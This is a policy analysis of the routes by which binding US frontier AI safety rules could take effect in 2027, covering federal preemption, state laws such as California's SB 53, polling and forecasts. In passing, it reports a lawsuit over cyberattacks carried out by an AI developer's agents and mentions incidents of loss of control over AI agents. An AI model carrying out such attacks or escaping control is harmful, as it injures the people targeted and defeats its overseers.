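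**The HIPAA privacy rule** protects medical records. Congress gave itself until August 1999 to pass a privacy law and told the federal health department to write a rule if it didn't. Congress missed the deadline, so the department wrote the rule. It overrides contrary state provisions unless they are "more stringent". The rule gives a hospital 30 days to provide a patient's records, but California requires copies within 15, and its shorter deadline stands.

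Courts compare HIPAA with state law one provision at a time, an approach that would answer one of the questions Trahan's revision leaves open. The system works but is complicated, because a health company operating in many states has to compare each state's rules on subjects such as HIV tests and mental health records. Still, the industry has worked under this system for more than twenty years. The comparison with AI is imperfect because most hospitals serve patients in one or two states, while AI developers offer the same model in all 50. Stricter rules in many states would therefore burden developers more.

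**California's Clean Air Act waiver** is an exception to a federal ban on separate state standards for new cars. Congress let California apply to set its own standards because the state had regulated first and had severe smog. Those standards must be at least as protective overall as the federal ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, and more than a dozen have. They can't change them, so carmakers have at most two sets of standards to meet.

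A federal AI law modeled on the Clean Air Act could let California keep a stricter safety law and let other states copy it exactly. This would address much of the industry's complaint about 50 different rules while letting one state legislature respond to new risks. But California would have little protection from an administration that opposed its policy, because the federal government could withdraw permission. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew it in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions of Congress canceling several waivers, including the one for California's phase-out of new gasoline cars, and California sued.

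### What voters think

Polls show strong support for regulating AI and opposition to blocking state laws, but they say little about the trade that Congress is considering.

In November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to put preemption in the defense bill, YouGov asked about the issue for the Institute for Family Studies. The institute's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57% opposed and 19% supported congressional efforts "to block states from regulating AI through military spending legislation". The quoted wording is the institute's summary; its announcement does not quote the question. Trump voters opposed the idea by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure, and Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%.

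The wording probably increased the opposition. "Block states" sounds harsher than "set one national standard", and some people may have disliked the use of a military bill. The question, as summarized, also didn't mention any federal rules to replace the state ones. The poll is good evidence that a moratorium is unpopular, but not that voters would reject a strong national law that limited the states.

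A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 used more neutral wording. Voters were asked who should have "a great deal of responsibility" for regulating AI and could choose more than one answer. Of those polled, 54% chose the technology industry, 51% the federal government and 39% state governments (Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)). Voters are thus somewhat more inclined to look to the federal government than to state governments, which helps supporters of a federal law but doesn't show that voters want it to stop states from regulating AI.

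Support for a federal regulator is even broader. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 80% of respondents nationally, including 79% of Republicans, favored a new agency that would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems", set best practices and enforce regulation. In a Pennsylvania survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of respondents, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

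None of these polls included the real choice. A better question would be, "Would you support a federal law requiring AI companies to have their safety plans audited if it also stopped states from adding their own requirements?" The answers would probably depend on how much people trusted Congress to keep the law up to date.

### Where the sides really differ

The dispute over preemption obscures some agreement about what Washington and the states should each do. On November 22 the National Governors Association said Washington should oversee national and international risks and states should govern uses of AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Obernolte, Bullock and Fiefia all accept some version of this division. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that four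 governors acknowledged that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. That is a reason to keep any arrangement easy to change.

They disagree about where development ends and use begins. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the June preemption language would cover California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of the state's law on labeling AI-generated content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophe. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up consumer protections without getting anything in return. The July clause is narrower, so it reduces this dispute but doesn't end it.

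A second disagreement is about whether Congress will revise its own law. People who expect regular updates can accept a federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, because Congress would correct any mistakes. Critics who point to CAN-SPAM and Section 230, which Congress has rarely amended, will want a floor that states can exceed, or at least an expiration date on the ceiling. Congress's record supports the critics, and because AI is changing faster than email did, an unrevised law would probably become outdated sooner.

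The choice also depends on trust in the federal enforcer. If a federal law replaced state rules and the Commerce Department lost interest in enforcing it, developers could be left almost unsupervised. State attorneys general could still sue under the FRONTIER Act, but only over duties that Congress and the department had written.

Finally, the sides disagree about whether to trade preemption for new federal powers. Bullock sees narrow preemption as a way to get federal expertise that the country may urgently need. ARI thinks Congress should create the federal powers without taking any from the states. Whether Congress could pass such a law depends on how many Republicans would vote for safety rules that gave the industry no relief from state rules, and Congress has never held a vote that would show how many would.

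## Which routes could produce binding rules in 2027?

AI developers will face new binding rules in 2027 even if no legislature passes another law, because the New York and Illinois safety laws take effect on January 1. Any further rules are more likely to come from states than from Congress. California's next governor wants to strengthen SB 53 quickly, whereas most of the main duties in a federal law passed in mid-2027 would probably not take effect before 2028.

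### When a law passes and when it binds anyone

People often confuse the date a law is signed with the date companies must start obeying it and the date an official can first take a company to court for breaking it. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, developers must report incidents, but they don't have to hire an auditor until January 1, 2028, and the attorney general can't penalize anyone before then for skipping an audit.

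Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Ninety-four days later, the largest developers had to follow a published safety framework, and the attorney general could sue those that did not. Legislators could set such an early date because each company writes its own framework, so no agency had to write rules first.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would take much longer to have its full effect. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, the calendar would be:

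| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Commerce can issue emergency orders; developers must publish a report with each new model; the ban on certain state rules begins |
| December 28, 2027 | Commerce's rules on frameworks and IVO licenses are due, along with a channel for incident reports |
| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have a published framework, an auditor and a federal registration |
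| One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with room for a client | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
| Within about six months of that | The first IVO reports are due |

If Commerce licensed the first suitable IVO on July 1, 2028, the largest developers would have until July 1, 2029, to hire one, and the first reports would arrive by about January 1, 2030. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so another president's appointees would receive the reports.

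If Commerce missed its December deadline, the framework duty would still begin in July 2028, because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover. But the IVO duty could not begin without a license, so an unwilling or understaffed department could postpone the assessments indefinitely.

State enforcement could also come late. A state attorney general may sue only after opting in under federal regulations, and the bill sets no deadline for writing those regulations. A state could argue that it may opt in without them, but until a court agreed, the U.S. attorney general might be the only enforcer.

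The ban on state rules would take effect without this delay. California could lose its framework requirement in July 2027, a year before the federal one began. Companies might also go six months without a federal channel for reporting incidents, although they would still have to tell the police about an imminent danger to life. Representative Trahan's November revision would avoid most of this gap if it let stricter state laws stand, because a state duty in force is stricter than a federal duty that has not begun.

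### A stand-alone federal bill

A separate bill could include duties, a regulator, penalties and emergency powers together. Even if every Democrat supported it, it would need the votes of four Republican senators and the president's signature. Sponsors must also introduce it in the new Congress and get it through committee, which they have not yet managed with the FRONTIER Act. A committee vote in the spring, a House vote by summer and a Senate vote in the fall would be quick for Congress, but possible if the text were mostly settled.

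The text of a federal bill is far from settled. Crowell & Moring lists several proposals besides the main safety bills. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and enters the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. Sponsors can borrow from all of these, but more proposals are likely to mean longer negotiations.

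A bill limited to incident reporting would have a better chance of binding companies in 2027. Senator Cantwell's framework would make developers promptly report events such as loss of control over an AI agent or the failure of a critical safeguard. If Congress passed such a bill by September, left state laws in place and had companies report to an existing office, the requirement could take effect 90 days later. Officials would then learn of failures that current state definitions miss, though reporting alone would not make any model safer.

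### The defense bill and spending bills

Congress has not finished this year's defense bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total military spending and the conflict with Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defense spending. The main AI provisions under discussion concern chips. According to Lau and colleagues, one proposal would permanently end exports of top AI chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using such chips remotely. It would bind chip sellers and cloud companies but would not set a safety standard for developers.

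If Congress does not pass the military bill by January 3, the bill dies, and the new Democratic majorities could write its replacement early in 2027. That would give sponsors of AI safety rules an unexpected early chance to add them, but leaders trying to pass an overdue bill would have good reason to keep new disputes out of it.

Congress usually passes the defense bill in December. A safety duty in the next one could become law in 2027, but if it took effect even 90 days later, it would not bind anyone until March 2028. Provisions with a clear military purpose would be the most suitable. Examples include mandatory tests of whether a model can help build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and security standards for model weights. Attaching them to a must-pass bill makes a veto less likely, although Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

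Spending bills also need the president's signature and 60 Senate votes to end debate. They are best suited to paying for enforcement and restricting what agencies do. For example, Congress could increase CAISI's budget or forbid the Justice Department to spend money on lawsuits against state safety laws. Neither provision would bind developers, but the second would protect state rules that do. Such restrictions normally last for one fiscal year.

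A large year-end spending package can also carry unrelated legislation. In December 2022, Congress used one to rewrite the rules for counting electoral votes. This route requires leaders to negotiate a full package. According to Legal 500, there is a growing risk that Congress will instead fund the Pentagon for a whole year with a stopgap bill, which would mostly continue existing spending and leave less room for additions. Budget reconciliation is little help because it covers only changes to spending, revenue and debt, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

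### A package with children's safety

The children's online safety bill that the House passed in June will expire on January 3 unless the Senate acts. The new House could reuse that text, which won 267 votes. Lau and colleagues reported last January that narrow children's bills, including some on AI chatbots, had support in both parties, while broader ones divided the parties over preemption and enforcement.

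A children's safety package could bring binding federal rules for chatbots fairly soon. It could also include a few duties for frontier AI developers, such as incident reporting, since the House Energy and Commerce Committee handles both subjects. Democrats could use children's safety to win Republican votes for AI safety rules, as the White House tried to use it to win votes for preemption. But parents' groups that have waited years for a children's law may not want it to depend on a dispute about catastrophic risk.

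### California's plan to strengthen SB 53

The strongest rules with a realistic chance of passing in 2027 are in California. On November 18, Governor Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of recursive self-improvement.

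CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors would not have to please companies to get hired.

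Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that California Governor Newsom wanted the legislature to act on AI safety bills before he left office. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills. State senator Josh Becker has proposed one on the pace of AI development, and state senator Jerry McNerney one on safety standards and evaluations.

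The 30-day plan has a procedural problem. The new legislature meets on December 7, and California's constitution normally bars committees from hearing a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. The earliest hearing for a bill introduced that day would normally be January 7, three days after Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Legislators could waive this waiting period with a three-fourths vote, or the governor could call a special session, where the rule does not apply.

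Under the state constitution, a law passed in a special session normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. If a special session ended on February 12, the law would take effect on May 14. Wolffe reports that such a law would take effect immediately, which is usually wrong. For that to happen, legislators would have to pass it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats held more than two-thirds of each house in the outgoing legislature. An urgency measure cannot create a new public office, so its sponsors would have to give any new powers to an existing agency.

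In the regular session, a bill could pass in September and bind companies from January 1, 2028. Becerra has called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly. Newsom plans an executive order in December telling agencies to prepare before the bills pass. The order can't impose the new duties on companies, but the preparation could make earlier start dates practical.

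The simpler changes could bind developers during 2027. A 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a wider definition of an incident require only a short amendment to SB 53 and an office that can receive the reports. Safety standards and auditor licenses will take longer because someone must first write the standards and the licensing rules.

### Utah and other states

Utah could act sooner than California could in its regular session. According to Keith, Representative Doug Fiefia told the December panel on preemption that he would bring back his frontier safety bill and that legislators were considering mandatory audits. Utah's session ends on March 5, and its laws normally take effect 60 days later, so new duties could begin in early May.

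White House objections helped stop the Utah bill in 2026. Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast, and now moves to the state Senate. The result suggests the White House's opposition did not hurt him with Republican voters, though his colleagues may still not defy it. A Utah law would add few duties for companies that already comply with the New York and Illinois laws. It would matter more in Congress, where supporters of safety rules need Republican votes.

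Democrats won full control of six more states in November, Lau and colleagues report. That removes one obstacle in each, but a frontier safety bill can still stall under one-party control, as one did in Massachusetts. AI bills may also address subjects other than frontier safety. Missouri legislators filed about 1,000 bills on December 1, including dozens on AI, data centers and license plate cameras, according to KCUR's *Missouri lawmakers may try to regulate AI, data centers and Flock cameras* (2026). The governor's priorities include standards for data centers.

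The quickest way for a state to get a frontier law is to copy an existing one. CSIS found that the state bills already share a common core. A state that copied Illinois's law in the spring could make it effective by the fall. The gain would be modest because the same companies would face nearly the same duties, but another attorney general could enforce them, and employees in that state might get whistleblower protection. The rules would also depend less on the three legislatures that have already acted.

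### Agency rules, lawsuits and ballot measures

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services could add requirements by regulation. The state normally requires 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so if the office proposed wider incident reporting on February 1, it could adopt the rule in the spring. It could adopt an emergency rule immediately if it found that public safety required one, but that rule would last only 90 days unless the office renewed or replaced it. Any rule must stay within the statute, so the office could fill gaps but not create a licensing system.

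California has less room to act this way. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that AVERI, the AI auditing group, urged Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers. Those powers would let him set conditions for the state's AI purchases, but the conditions would not bind companies that don't sell to the state.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also trying to apply existing law through the courts. CalMatters reports that he sued OpenAI in November to hold it liable for cyberattacks that its agents carried out. If he wins, other developers will have a strong reason to take more care, but a contested case could easily last beyond 2027.

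Ballot measures are a poor route for 2027. Crowell & Moring count more than 40 that voters passed in November 2026, but these restricted data centers, not AI models. New York has no citizen initiative, and Illinois allows only a narrow kind that could not create AI rules. Californians normally vote on initiatives in November of even years, so their next chance is 2028, but Washington, Ohio and Maine hold such votes in odd years.

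Initiatives are also hard to correct. In California, the legislature can't amend one without another public vote unless the initiative allows it. AI rules may need revision every year, so the sponsors of an AI initiative would have to include that permission.

### Drafting choices that save time

The simplest way to save time is to set an early start date. SB 53 shows that 94 days is enough for duties that companies can carry out themselves. However, the state may not be ready in time. California had no official system for incident reports when the law took effect. Legislators can reduce this problem by starting disclosure duties first and audits later, as Illinois did.

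**Delegated rulemaking** shortens the legislative debate but moves part of the work to an agency. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write its rules, including time for public comment. The commerce secretary could appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which might save months. But the department has already missed the deadline for its list of "onerous" state laws, and forcing an agency to act usually takes a lawsuit.

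Congress could instead write default rules that apply if the agency is late. It did this in a 1984 law on hazardous waste, which banned the disposal of certain wastes on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards in time. The ban gave companies a reason to want the agency to finish. For AI, the default could be the framework requirements already in force in California. But a badly written default could do harm for years if the agency never replaced it.

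**Adjustable thresholds** let sponsors pass a bill without settling exactly which companies it should cover in 2030. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. Commerce would have to review them at least every two years, and a change could not take effect until 180 days after publication. A better clause would let the agency raise or lower them within fixed limits, such as 10^25 to 10^27 operations. That flexibility would give companies less certainty, and both they and safety groups would lobby the agency at every review.

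The threshold clause also shows a sign of hasty drafting. It refers to definitions in "subsections (o) and (v)", but the bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to dispute that reading.

**A sunset** can win votes from members who fear a permanent mistake, but its length matters less than when it starts. If Congress added a three-year limit on preemption to the July bill and passed it on July 1, 2027, the preemption would expire on July 1, 2030, about six months after the first IVO reports in the calendar above. For most of those three years, states would have lost their power while no IVO was judging the largest developers' safeguards. Congress could instead start each part of the preemption when the matching federal duty begins, and count the three years from then.

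A state can also write duties that **yield to an equivalent federal rule**, as the three existing laws do in different ways. This answers the objection that a state should wait for Congress. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* reports that Daniel Didech, who filed Illinois's first frontier safety bill, would prefer strong federal regulation to 50 state laws. But a state might give up its rule for a federal one that nobody enforces, so the clause that yields to federal law should apply only once the federal duty is in force, and should stop applying if federal enforcement stops.

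### How the routes compare

The dates in the table assume quick passage, and the ratings of strength are judgments about what each route could plausibly carry.

| Route | Earliest likely start of new duties | Reach | Strength | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone federal bill | Late 2027 for reporting; 2028 or later for most duties | National | Potentially the highest | High; repeal needs a new law |
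| Annual defense bill | Early 2028, unless this year's bill slips | National, or military suppliers only | Moderate, mainly testing and security | High for permanent provisions |
| Spending bill | Fall 2027 | Mostly federal agencies | Low for developers | Usually one year |
| Children's safety package | Late 2027 or 2028 | National | High for chatbots, low for frontier risks | High |
| Strengthening SB 53 | Spring 2027 in a special session; otherwise January 2028 | One state, but companies may comply nationally | High if the main recommendations survive | Fairly high, unless Congress preempts it |
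| Utah's bill or a copied law | May 2027 in Utah; fall elsewhere | One state | Moderate | Fairly high, unless Congress preempts it |
| New York regulation | Spring or summer 2027 | One state, but companies may comply nationally | Low to moderate | Moderate; the office can reverse it |
| Ballot measure | Late 2027 in a few states; after November 2028 in California | One state | Depends on the text | Very high, and hard to correct |

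### Forecasts for 2027

The most direct forecasts come from the December 1 panel. Keith reports that Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and that Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a president to sign one within a year. Matt Schruers of CCIA expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. None of them gave a probability. Their shared doubt is somewhat more credible because they want different laws, though Fiefia and Schruers also have reasons to emphasize or play down what Congress can do.

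Congress probably has about a 15% chance of enacting broad safety duties for frontier developers in 2027. Democratic control, public concern and several bipartisan bills make that chance higher than it is for an ordinary bill. The need for Trump's signature, the lack of an agreed text and the dispute over state law keep it low. The chance that such duties would also bind companies before the end of the year is probably about 5%. Both chances could rise quickly after another serious incident, or if Trump said clearly that he would sign a particular bill.

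The chance that at least one state enacts new or stronger frontier safety duties in 2027 is much higher, perhaps 90%. California accounts for most of that chance, because the incoming governor, the outgoing governor and several legislators already agree on the general plan. The chance for California alone is about 80%, but the chance that new duties take effect there during 2027 is only about 35%, because that would require a special session or a two-thirds vote. These figures are judgments, and the California ones depend heavily on what Becerra does in his first weeks in office.
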